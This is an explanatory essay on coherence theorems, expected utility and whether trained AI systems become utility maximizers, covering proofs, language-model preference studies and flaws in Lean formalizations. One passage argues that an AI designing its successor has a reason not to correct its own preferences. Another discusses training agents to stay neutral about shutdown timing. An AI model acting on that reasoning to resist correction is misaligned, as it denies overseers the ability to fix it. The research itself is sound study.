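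Mamou's division of labour suits the forecast about AI, because a forecaster doesn't have to decide what it is rational to care about. The forecaster still has to propose a description of outcomes and give evidence that the machine's choices depend on it in a fairly simple way. Shah accepts that a system with an explicitly programmed utility function would probably pursue goals, since any function people can write down must be fairly simple.

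### A theorem about final states

In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell proved a small theorem that avoids the triviality objection by giving value only to the state of the world at a final time T. At each time step, the world is in one of finitely many states. The agent sees the state and chooses an action, and the two together determine the next state. If all final states are equally good, every policy is optimal, so Wentworth and Lorell ask whether a policy is also optimal for some assignment of unequal values.

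For some policies, calling an agent an expected utility maximizer tells us nothing about its behaviour. Suppose an agent can move between any of three rooms at each step, and its policy is always to stay where it is. If that policy is optimal, the first room must be at least as good as the other two, because an agent that stays there could have moved to either. The same is true of the second and third rooms, so all three must be equally good, and every other policy would be optimal too.

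The general proof works backwards from the end.

1. Let V(s, T) be the value of final state s. At earlier times, V(s, t) is the highest V(s′, t+1) among the states s′ that the agent can reach from s in one step.
2. A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a reachable state with the highest V.
3. Suppose that from one state an optimal policy moves to A when it could have moved to B, and from another state, at the same time step, it moves to B when it could have moved to A. Then V(A, t) ≥ V(B, t) and V(B, t) ≥ V(A, t), so the two are equal.
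4. V(A, t) is the value of the final state that the policy reaches from A, and likewise for B. Those two final states must therefore be equally good.
5. These equalities form chains. If the chains connect all the final states, then all the final states have the same value.

The argument also works for policies that are only nearly optimal. If the value of every choice the policy makes is within a small amount ε of the best available, and the policy sometimes chooses A over B and sometimes B over A, then the values of A and B differ by at most ε.

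Without the restriction to final states, any policy would again be optimal, because we could reward whatever it does at each step enough to outweigh everything later. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence is a substantial requirement only for agents that mainly pursue long-range objectives.

### Cycles and gaps

Wentworth and Lorell also describe exactly which policies are optimal only when all final states are equally good. They say these are the policies whose inconsistent choices connect all the final states, and they define an inconsistency as choosing A over B in one place and B over A in another. Taken literally, this definition is too narrow. Suppose there is one step and there are three starting states:

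- From the first, the agent can reach X or Y, and picks X.
- From the second, it can reach Y or Z, and picks Y.
- From the third, it can reach Z or X, and picks Z.

The policy never reverses its choice between any two states. But if it is optimal, X is at least as good as Y, Y at least as good as Z, and Z at least as good as X, so all three must be equally good. Wentworth and Lorell treat a cycle as an inconsistency near the end of their proof, so the idea is sound. But a formal definition would have to include cycles explicitly.

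One way to do this is to draw arrows between final states. An arrow goes from A to B if, starting from some state at some time, the policy ends in A when it could have ended in B. The policy is optimal if and only if no arrow leads from a less valuable state to a more valuable one. The corrected theorem is that if you can follow arrows from every final state to every other, the policy is optimal only when all final states are equally valuable, and otherwise it is optimal for some unequal values too.

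If following arrows can take us from any final state to any other, all the final states must have the same value. Otherwise, there is a final state from which we can't reach all the others. We can give that state and every final state reachable from it a value of 0, and give the rest a value of 1. No arrow leads from a state with value 0 to one with value 1, so the policy is optimal for values that are not all equal.

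*Coherence of Caches and Agents* has a similar cycle, in which an agent trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. It also shows that the conclusion depends on how we treat ties. If the agent may break ties however it likes, the three items must have equal value. If it must randomize between tied options, then always making the same choice shows a strict preference, and no assignment of values fits the cycle.

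An agent with a preferential gap can also produce this kind of cycle. Let X be the Fabergé egg, Y the wedding album and Z the egg with a dollar. The agent may keep the egg when offered the album, keep the album when offered the egg with a dollar, and take the egg with a dollar over the egg alone. These choices fit a numerical ranking only if all three options have equal value, yet in each starting state the agent prefers no available alternative to what it takes. The theorem therefore shows that no informative numerical ranking explains the policy, not that the agent has chosen a dominated option. As in the example with the red and green lights, the policy is dominated if the starting states are equally likely and we evaluate it as a lottery, but not if we compare results state by state.

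### When each state can be reached in only one way

A commenter objected that the theorem is empty if the agent always starts in the same place and only one path leads to each state. In that case, every policy is optimal for some set of values that are not all equal, as long as the agent ever has a choice. One such set gives each final state minus one point for every departure from the policy on the path to it. Following the policy from any state adds no departures, so no alternative gives a better result.

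Environments of this kind are common. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so if the state is the text so far, each text can be reached in only one way. Another commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* concluded that every language model would then count as coherent, and found this unsatisfying.

This is the triviality objection again. If we include the full history in each state, no two paths lead to the same state, and the theorem no longer excludes any policies. It excludes some only when different pasts can lead to the same state, because we can then compare what the agent does after each of them.

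Wentworth and Lorell accepted that the objection was technically correct. They replied that their theorem assumes the agent sees the entire state of the world, which no real agent does. A realistic version would have to cover agents that see only part of it. That is a reasonable goal for further work, but they acknowledge that their proof fails for such agents, because the value of a state doesn't determine what an agent should do when it doesn't know which state it is in.

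### When can a reward express a goal?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards, which are numbers it receives after each step. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, maximizing the expected sum of such numbers captures everything we mean by a goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires of an agent's preferences over probability distributions of histories.

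The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough to define a reward for each step if that reward can depend on the whole history. They guarantee a utility function u over histories, and we can define the reward for each step as the amount by which it raises u. But computing that reward may require a complete memory of the past. In practice, rewards usually depend only on the latest step, and guaranteeing a reward of that kind requires a fifth axiom.

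Let xA be step x followed by the history A. The axiom requires that each step x has a discount factor γ(x) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

u(xA) − u(xB) = γ(x) · (u(A) − u(B))

Bowling and colleagues state this as indifference between two lotteries, so it refers only to preferences. It means putting the same step before two histories can shrink the difference between their utilities but can't reverse it. If B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, the equation becomes u(xA) = u(x) + γ(x)·u(A). The reward for step x is therefore u(x), and the utility of any history is the discounted sum of its rewards.

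Some simple goals violate the fifth axiom. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms, each with a left and a right button, and its goal is to press a different button in each room. If it presses left in the first room, it prefers right in the second, and if it presses right, it prefers left. Because this preference changes with the first press, no reward that depends only on the latest step can express the goal. Adding a record of the first press to the agent's observations solves the problem, which is another case of describing outcomes more finely.

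Other goals violate the original axioms. Suppose a company wants as much profit as possible, as long as its expected safety score is not below zero. Option P gives a profit of 1 and a safety score of −1, and option Q gives a profit of 0 and a safety score of 1.

| Lottery | Expected profit | Expected safety score | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P for certain | 1 | −1 | No |
| Even chance of P or Q | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
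| P for certain, mixed equally with Q | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Even chance of P or Q, mixed equally with Q | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |

The company prefers the even chance to P for certain. But it prefers an equal mixture of P and Q to an equal mixture of the even chance and Q. This reversal violates independence, and Gustafsson's money pump exploits reversals of this kind.

The reward hypothesis is therefore a substantial claim about preferences, but it does little to constrain behaviour. Any policy that depends only on the current state is optimal if the reward is 1 for the action the policy takes in that state and 0 for every other action.

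In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) argue that reward maximization is not enough when the agent's current observations leave out relevant parts of the past. They use "coherence" differently, to mean a good fit between an agent and its surroundings. For example, skilled Tetris players rotate pieces on the screen instead of in their heads. Harutyunyan and her co-authors accept that such behaviour may maximize reward, but deny that reward maximization drives it. Their argument is about how agents learn, so it doesn't conflict with the theorem of Bowling and colleagues.

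### Measuring coherence in small environments

Some learned systems store an estimate of how valuable each state is, and anyone who knows the environment can check these estimates for coherence without knowing what the system is trying to achieve. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives the example of a game where a player has ten turns to change a whole number, and only the final number counts. From 23, the four possible moves lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. The value of holding 23 with five turns left must therefore equal the highest value of holding any of those four numbers with four turns left. If a system's estimates violate this condition, they are not the correct values for any utility function over final numbers.

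Another method measures how coherent a policy is by comparing the probability that it is optimal for randomly chosen rewards with the probability of getting it by choosing actions at random. Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, and in each the agent can stay or move to the other. Each of these four actions has a reward drawn uniformly from the same range, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Moving back and forth is best with probability 7/24. Otherwise it is best to settle in the room with the higher reward for staying.

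| In room A | In room B | Probability of being optimal | Divided by 1/4, the probability under random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Stay | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | Move | 17/48 | 1.42 |
| Move | Stay | 17/48 | 1.42 |
| Move | Move | 7/24 | 1.17 |

The policy that always stays put again does worst, because one room is almost certain to be better than the other.

A group of alignment researchers tested a version of this measure on 10,000 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and four actions. In half of them they computed an optimal policy for random rewards, and in the other half they chose a policy at random. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from the first group, the policy's estimated coherence is p/(1 − p). The most useful feature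 for telling them apart was how often the policy stayed in the same state.

The score depends on how the rewards are chosen. The researchers preferred to reward only some of the moves, since such reward functions are simpler, but they were unsure how strongly to favour simplicity. They also acknowledged that the measure is too hard to compute for real AI systems in most environments. Studies of language models therefore ask the models to choose between described outcomes instead.

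## Do training and competition favour expected utility maximizers?

The forecast about advanced AI depends on a process that removes dominated strategies, and training is the obvious candidate. Developers keep the versions of a system that score well and discard the others, and competition between companies has a similar effect. Neither process checks whether a system satisfies the axioms. Whether they favour expected utility maximizers depends on which behaviour they penalize.

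### Selection theorems

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth proposed looking for theorems about the kind of agent a selection process produces. Such a theorem has to specify the process, the range of environments it operates in, and the structure the surviving agents will have. The process can be natural selection, machine learning or a market. *Understanding Selection Theorems* gives the examples of a researcher who scraps some agent designs and keeps others, and of traders who go bankrupt if they trade badly.

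The structure includes what an agent's goals are about. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assigns utilities to the prizes in lotteries, while AI researchers often assign them to states of the world or to whole histories. Wentworth thought human goals fit neither description, because people care about things they only infer, such as whether a friend is happy.

Coherence theorems would supply only part of a selection theorem. As Wentworth noted in *Selection Theorems*, a proof that a strategy is dominated shows that another strategy does better, and we expect selection to favour that other strategy, all else being equal. But the dominated strategy may take less computation, or its losses may arise only in situations that never come up during training.

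### A theorem about world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that goes from an agent's abilities to its structure. It shows that an agent able to reach many different goals must contain a model of its environment, which anyone can recover by observing what the agent does when given various goals. The theorem makes these assumptions:

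- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. It has at least two actions, and it can get from any state to any other.
- The probability that an action leads from one state to another doesn't change over time.
- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.
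- The agent's choice of action is deterministic. For every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. From the agent's behaviour alone, one can compute an estimate P̂ such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, so δ is also 0.5. The estimate is then within 0.1 of the truth if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and within 0.01 if it can handle goals of depth 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences of sub-goals.

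The proof gives the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. For example, to estimate how often a lever opens a door, we let the agent bet either that the door will open at most k times if it pulls the lever 100 times, or that it will open more than k times. The agent's first move shows which bet it has chosen. A competent agent picks the more probable one. We raise k from zero until the agent switches, and if it switches at about 30, the door opens on about 30% of pulls. An agent that sometimes fails may switch too early or too late, which is why the bound depends on δ.

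Richens and colleagues also tested a version of this method on trained agents. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to reach deeper goals. The method worked even on agents that clearly violated the competence assumption.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent has a model of everything. With n = 101 and δ = 0.5, the error bound for an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is 0.002, which is 20 times the probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about such events. An agent that pursues only immediate results may have no recoverable model, because it needs to know which action is most likely to produce a result, but not how likely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment or choose at random, and to agents that can reach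 fewer goals.

A world model gives the probability that pulling the lever opens the door, but unlike a utility function, it doesn't specify whether the agent wants the door open. In this theorem, somebody else gives the agent its goal. Richens and colleagues contrast their result with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goal from its behaviour and a world model, whereas they infer the world model from the agent's behaviour and goal.

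An agent with preferential gaps can satisfy every assumption of Richens and colleagues' theorem. Told to obtain either the Fabergé egg or the wedding album, it pursues whichever it is more likely to get, which doesn't require ranking one above the other. The theorem doesn't assume axioms of rationality, which Richens and colleagues say current agents don't satisfy. It does assume that, for each goal, the agent comes close to maximizing expected utility, if success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, so the theorem can't be evidence that agents do this.

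### Bales's case against the forecast

Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, considers the argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least roughly as capable as humans at cognitive tasks, will act as if it maximizes expected utility. The argument has three premises, and he rejects them all:

- Exploitability: for each von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom, an agent that violates it will accept some series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss.
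- Avoidance: AGI will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that AGI acts as if it maximizes expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

The argument from exploitability fails for continuity, because the nearest thing to a money pump doesn't guarantee a loss. Bales also doubts that a swindler could profit from an agent that will pay for tiny chances of something it values infinitely. If someone offers the agent infinite value for £100, the agent has to consider whether giving the money to a probable liar is the best way to pursue infinite value. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the argument for completeness works when the aim is to model behaviour, though he doesn't defend this in detail.

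His main objection to avoidance is that being immune to exploitation brings few benefits and has drawbacks. An exploiter must know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have something suitable to trade. In practice, people exploit each other through fraud, threats and better information, and these methods also work against expected utility maximizers. An agent could also lose without an exploiter, if ordinary events happened to present the wrong series of choices. But this would give it a reason to protect itself only against series that are likely to occur.

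Removing inconsistencies takes effort that developers could instead spend on, for example, teaching the system about financial markets. Exact maximization also becomes computationally intractable when the agent describes the world in enough detail.

Bales identifies another drawback for an AI that designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To give its successor transitive preferences, it must drop or reverse one of these. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI considers paying to make things worse. The original AI's current preferences therefore give it a reason not to make this change, whereas Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to remove its own vulnerabilities.

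Bales also points out that successful institutions can be exploitable. Three members of a company's board may each have transitive preferences and still produce a cycle when they vote, with majorities for X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Companies face strong competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote. Bales doesn't treat this as decisive. It is also fairly weak evidence about AI, because a company can't retrain its directors to agree.

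He argues that the forecast is uninformative by itself, because some utility function fits any behaviour. He concludes that it needs independent evidence about what AGI is likely to value, which might come from studying current training methods or from reasons to expect simple utility functions.

Bales still thinks expected utility theory is useful for thinking about AI. The risk of exploitation probably pushes systems somewhat closer to expected utility maximization, especially in situations that they often face and in which others are likely to exploit them. He would use the theory alongside other models, such as game theory and informal accounts of what it is to pursue a goal.

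### Approximate maximization without a proof

People who expect AI to maximize expected utility can accept much of this. Yudkowsky, for example, expected only that AI would appear coherent. Their argument doesn't need a theorem. Cyclic preferences waste resources and training penalizes waste, so more capable systems should waste less.

Training methods give this view some further support, because they usually score behaviour with a single number. When developers train a language model on human judgements, for example, they first fit a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the language model to produce answers that score higher. Raters have to pick a winner, so the reward model ranks every pair of answers, including any that the raters could not rank themselves. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* criticizes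 the practice of making raters pick a winner.

If the score ranks the egg above the album, training will teach an agent to take the egg, and any gap between them will tend to disappear from its behaviour. This happens because the developers' score is complete, not because the gap led the agent to pursue a dominated strategy. An agent that remembers what it has turned down can avoid such strategies while keeping its gaps. Where the score doesn't rank the options, or the agent faces choices unlike those in training, the argument from waste gives no reason to expect the gaps to disappear. Training can also reward an agent for having them.

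The argument is stronger for cyclic preferences, because an agent that keeps giving up resources to return to where it started lowers its score. But this matters only if the agent encounters the cycle often enough during training.

### Preferences in language models

The best-known evidence that preferences become more coherent as systems improve comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 language models, 18 of them open-source, and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options swapped and combined the answers into a probability of choosing each outcome.

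To see whether a utility function could account for the answers, they fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome x as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as μ(x) rises.

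The fitted utilities predicted the answers of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues also drew sets of three outcomes at random and checked whether the models' preferences among them formed a cycle. The largest models had cycles in less than 1% of the sets, compared with the 25% expected if each pair were settled by a coin toss.

They then tested whether the utility of a gamble was close to the average utility of its prizes. Some gambles had stated odds, such as a 50% chance of $100. In others, the model had to judge the odds itself, as when it compared a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election with particular candidates winning. In both cases, the gap between the two utilities shrank as models became more capable.

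In a further test, models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is much better than chance if there are many paintings, but it still leaves a large share of choices unexplained.

These results are good evidence against the view that the models' stated preferences are random. They are weaker evidence about what the models would do when a choice requires them to give something up. The method also hides one kind of inconsistency, because a model that always picks the first option reverses its choice when the order changes but looks indifferent after averaging.

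Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, systematically varied the forced choices that Mazeika and colleagues had used and found more incoherence. They concluded that earlier claims of coherence may have been overstated. However, models given time to reason were less incoherent than those that weren't.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms separately. In each test, the model could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

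- Completeness: does the model make the same choice when the options swap places? One question offered $100 today or $105 tomorrow.
- Transitivity: are its choices among three options consistent?
- Continuity: the model chooses between $20 for certain and a gamble that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. As p rises from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points, does its choice switch only once?
- Independence: does its ranking of two options stay the same after both are mixed with a third?

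Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose between gambles and certain sums almost exactly according to their expected value. But it strongly preferred an urn with known 50–50 odds to one with unknown odds, whatever the size of the prize. People often do the same. If someone prefers the known urn whichever colour wins, no single probability for the unknown urn can explain their choices.

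In the tests of continuity and independence, Tak and colleagues told the models to maximize their monetary gain. The results therefore show how well a model follows a goal it was given, not whether its own preferences satisfy the axioms. One published transcript raises a similar doubt. Asked to choose between $20 and $30, Qwen3-4B reasoned that it couldn't receive money and should answer "Indifferent", but then answered with the $30.

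### Why forced choices can't test completeness

None of these studies can distinguish a preferential gap from indifference, because a model that must name an option will name one whether or not it prefers that option. The problem is especially clear in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which measures completeness only by how likely the model's answer is to be one of the options on the menu.

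| Study | What it counts as completeness | How an agent with a gap would score |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Confident choices that survive changes in order and wording | Low if it picks at random, high if it always picks the same option |
| Tak and colleagues | The same choice when the options swap places | Low if it picks at random, high if it always picks the same option |
| *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* | An answer from the menu | Perfect if it always names an option |

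An agent can also fail the first two measures even though its preferences are complete. An expected utility maximizer that is indifferent between all outcomes satisfies the completeness axiom, but if it breaks ties at random, it will look neither confident nor consistent. Tak and colleagues allow an agent to report indifference, and they correctly count an answer such as "incomparable" as a violation, since the axiom rules out gaps in preferences. But their overall score combines such answers with mere sensitivity to the order of the options.

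Researchers could instead test for gaps by adding a small bonus to one of the options. A model with a gap between an egg and an album might choose the egg about half the time, whichever item comes with an extra dollar, but always take the extra dollar when the two items are the same.

A Thurstonian model can't reproduce this pattern. For an extra dollar to settle the choice between two eggs, its value must be large compared with the random variation in the egg's utility. The same must be true of the album, but then at least one of the extra dollars would also tip the choice between an egg and an album. A poor fit on outcomes like these would therefore be evidence of a gap, while a good fit on 500 unrelated outcomes is weak evidence about whether there are any.

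### Training for the axioms

In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) proposes using the axioms in training. Developers could compute penalties from a model's answers to made-up problems, without needing human feedback or correct answers. Andrews doesn't train a model himself.

One penalty is the amount a bookmaker could be certain to win by betting with the model at its stated probabilities, divided by the total stakes. The agent that gave rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.6 lost 20 cents on two $1 tickets, so its penalty would be 0.20/2 = 0.1.

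Another penalty applies to inconsistent purchases. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on fruit. It buys five pears when apples cost $1 and pears $2, but five apples when the prices are reversed. Each time, it could have bought the other bundle for $5, so no utility function that always favours more fruit explains both purchases. The choices become consistent only if we ignore alternatives that cost less than the full budget but at least half of it, which gives an efficiency score of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.5. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on such tests in a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, but notes that these involved only two goods and relatively few budgets.

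A third penalty checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function together explain how a model divides money between bets. Andrews knows of no study that has applied this kind of test to language models.

The penalties wouldn't make a model safe, because a model that satisfies every axiom can still have terrible goals. Andrews also says that his tests have to use finite sets of choices, which can't violate a continuity condition. The continuity test that Tak and colleagues used therefore can't detect a violation of the axiom itself. It checks whether a model switches its choice once as the odds improve, but an agent that puts survival first would also switch once.

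Some evidence suggests that training can reduce violations even when nobody is trying to reduce them. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a language model for forecasting events accurately. Its forecasts also became more consistent with each other, although consistency wasn't part of the reward. The forecast about advanced AI relies on this kind of effect, but this example concerns beliefs rather than preferences. Beliefs can be scored against what happens, and inconsistent probabilities can't all be accurate. An agent's preference between the egg and the album can't be scored in a similar way.

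Penalizing inconsistent purchases would probably remove preferential gaps as well as cycles. A model with a gap between apples and pears might buy five pears in one conversation and five apples in another. If it only ever faces one of these choices, it never passes up a bundle it prefers to the one it takes. If it makes both purchases, it could have had ten apples and ten pears for the same money, and a model that knew about both choices could plan for this. But the penalty applies in either case, so it would train the model to rank apples against pears even where the gap does no harm.

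### Training for preferential gaps

Cullen and colleagues, whose gridworld agents can choose how long a game lasts, train in the opposite direction. They call their training reward DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* explains, they score the agents partly on neutrality, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available lengths:

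Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) · log₂ Pr(L = l)

Here Pr(L = l) is the probability that the agent's history has length l, and the sum runs over the available lengths. With two lengths, an agent that chooses them equally often scores 1. An agent that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always chooses it scores 0.

The agents' near-optimal scores don't by themselves show that the agents have gaps, because an agent that is indifferent between the lengths could also choose them equally often. The test is whether an agent still chooses them equally often when the longer game offers an extra coin, but always takes the extra coin when the lengths are the same.

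## Which of these results have been checked by a proof assistant?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has had a machine-checked proof since 2018. Nobody appears to have published one for Gustafsson's money pumps or Petersen's propositions, although the dispute is mainly about those arguments. The existing proofs of representation theorems don't concern losses, but they show how much can depend on the exact wording of an axiom. One version, for example, contains a continuity axiom that no agent with any preference can satisfy.

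### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in Isabelle

*Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) proves in Isabelle that an expected utility function exists if and only if preferences satisfy rationality, continuity and independence. The proof assumes completeness, because it defines rational preferences as complete and transitive.

The definitions are in the main file, Parsert's *Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*. A lottery is a probability mass function, which gives each outcome a probability. Independence requires that, for all lotteries X, Y and Z and every p greater than 0 and at most 1,

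X ≿ Y if and only if pX + (1−p)Z ≿ pY + (1−p)Z

This condition differs from the usual axiom, which is a one-way implication that starts from a strict preference, but it implies that axiom. If X ≻ Y, the mixture with X is at least as good as the mixture with Y. If the reverse were also true, the condition would give Y ≿ X, which contradicts X ≻ Y.

Continuity requires that if X ≿ Y ≿ Z, there is a p from 0 to 1 such that pX + (1−p)Z ∼ Y. The agent that puts survival first violates this condition, because it is not indifferent between $1 and any mixture of $2 and death.

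Isabelle requires a proof even for steps that a textbook would skip. Parsert's definition of independence always puts the shared lottery Z second in the mixture, so applying it to a mixture with Z first takes a separate lemma. According to a comment in the file, this lemma never appears in the literature and is less trivial than it looks. The file also shows where each assumption is needed. Many of the early lemmas hold for any set of outcomes, and Parsert assumes finitely many outcomes only when the proof needs a best and a worst one.

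### A faulty continuity axiom in Lean

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) presents a Lean version of the theorem, together with the result that any two utility functions for the same preferences differ only in scale and starting point. Like Fallenstein's construction, the proof compares each outcome with gambles between a best and a worst one. It takes three steps unless the agent is indifferent between everything.

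1. For each outcome x, find the one probability α for which the agent is indifferent between x and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability α and the worst otherwise. Let u(x) = α.
2. In any lottery, replace each outcome with its matching gamble. By independence, the agent is indifferent between the original lottery and the result, which is a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome in this gamble equals the lottery's expected utility.
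3. The agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, so it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

For example, suppose the best outcome is $10, the worst is nothing, and the agent finds $4 exactly as good as a 60% chance of $10. Then u($4) = 0.6, and a coin toss between $10 and $4 is as good as an 80% chance of $10.

The first step needs continuity, which has at least three versions.

| Version | Condition on X, Y and Z | What must exist |
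|---|---|---|
| Usual axiom | X ≻ Y ≻ Z | Mixtures of X and Z strictly better and strictly worse than Y, with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Parsert and Kaliszyk | X ≿ Y ≿ Z | A mixture of X and Z exactly as good as Y, with a probability from 0 to 1 |
| Li | X ≿ Y ≿ Z and X ≻ Z | Mixtures of X and Z strictly better and strictly worse than Y, with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 |

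Li's version combines the weak condition on Y from the Isabelle proof with the strict conclusion of the usual axiom. Together with the other axioms, it rules out all strict preferences.

1. Suppose an agent strictly prefers X to Z, and let Y be X itself. Completeness gives X ≿ X, so Li's condition holds.
2. Li's axiom then requires some p strictly between 0 and 1 for which pX + (1−p)Z ≻ X.
3. By independence, mixing both sides of X ≻ Z with X keeps their order, so X ≻ pX + (1−p)Z.
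4. The last two lines contradict each other, so the agent cannot strictly prefer X to Z. Since X and Z were arbitrary and preferences are complete, the agent is indifferent between all lotteries.

That means an agent that prefers $10 to nothing would have to prefer some gamble between the two to a certain $10. Li proves the third line as a separate claim but doesn't apply it to this case.

Lean reports no error because every statement follows from contradictory assumptions. The existence theorem is still true under the printed axioms, but it covers only agents that are indifferent between everything, whose preferences can be represented by a utility of 0 for every outcome. The uniqueness theorem also becomes trivial, since only constant functions represent total indifference.

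The converse fails, because an ordinary expected utility maximizer that prefers $10 to nothing violates the printed axioms. Checking such an agent against each axiom would have exposed the mistake. Li reports checking that preferences based on utility satisfy all the axioms, but the code printed for this test covers only independence. The printed continuity axiom can't be proved for these preferences unless the utility function is constant.

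The problem is easily fixed by applying the axiom only when X ≻ Y ≻ Z, which makes it the usual axiom. The proof that α exists must then handle two cases separately, setting α to 1 if the agent is indifferent between X and Y, and to 0 if it is indifferent between Y and Z. The printed argument works unchanged in the remaining case.

The paper states the axiom several times, in ordinary notation and in Lean, always with the weak condition, so the fault isn't a misprint in one formula. When Y is the same as X, the axiom needs to allow a probability of 1. Li's version excludes the probabilities 0 and 1, which is part of the reason Li considers it more precise than the classical one.

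The Lean excerpt in Li's appendix also stops before the end of the existence proof. It defines the utility function and proves some of its properties, but the last two steps of the construction appear only as an outline in words. Li refers readers to a public repository for the complete code, which would avoid the contradiction if its conditions on both sides of Y are strict.

### Assumptions that an audit doesn't list

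Lean has a command, `#print axioms`, that lists the global axioms on which a proof depends. Most ordinary mathematics in Lean uses up to three:

- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- One can choose an element from any nonempty collection.
- Equivalent objects become equal once we group them into classes.

The command also shows whether a proof contains `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing step. But it doesn't list the assumptions in the theorem's statement or definitions. Li makes completeness and continuity part of the definition of a preference relation, so the command wouldn't list either of them. A theorem about preferences can therefore pass this check even if nothing interesting satisfies its definitions.

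Li's paper also declares some global axioms in examples that apply the theorem to AI and to choices between stocks. In one example, a program compares lotteries over four companies' shares and always returns that the first is at least as good as the second. It gives the same answer when the lotteries are swapped, so it is indifferent between all of them, although a comment describes it as always preferring the first option. Li declares as an axiom that this program satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and it does, because total indifference is the only pattern that the faulty continuity axiom allows. The function meant to compute the program's utilities is a placeholder that returns 0 for every share, although a comment beside it shows outputs such as 0.85 and 0.72.

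Under another axiom, a model that learns from examples of human choices has complete and transitive preferences whenever there is at least one example, no two examples directly contradict each other, and the model's preferences match every example. This axiom is false. Suppose the only example ranks the egg above the album, and the model's relation ≿ holds for that pair and no other. The model's preferences match the example, but they aren't complete, because completeness requires the egg to be ranked at least as good as itself. Li's definition allows this relation, since the default, which is based on expected utility, can be replaced with another. Lean can derive any statement from a false axiom, so nothing that relies on this one counts as proved, but the main theorem doesn't rely on it.

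Li defines what it would take for an AI system's preferences to be aligned with human ones, but the definition does not match its description. According to a comment, one condition makes the system avoid catastrophic outcomes. The condition requires only that, for every lottery with some chance of catastrophe, there is a lottery that the system likes at least as much. Since the system likes any lottery at least as much as itself, the condition excludes nothing. The definition also includes the faulty continuity axiom, so only a system that is indifferent between everything, including catastrophes, could satisfy the definition.

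### Wakker's theorem and a false condition

Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, worked on a theorem by the decision theorist Peter Wakker. It is about options with several components, such as the amounts of money you would receive in different states of the world. Under certain conditions, an agent ranks these options by a sum

V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ)

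where each function V gives the value of one component. Expected utility has this form, with each component's value equal to the state's probability times the utility of the result.

Their Lean theorem is conditional. It assumes a requirement called double cancellation, which for two components can be written as follows: if (a, y) ≿ (b, z) and (b, x) ≿ (c, y), then (a, x) ≿ (c, z). Any agent that ranks options by a sum satisfies this. Its first two preferences mean that

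V₁(a) + V₂(y) ≥ V₁(b) + V₂(z)

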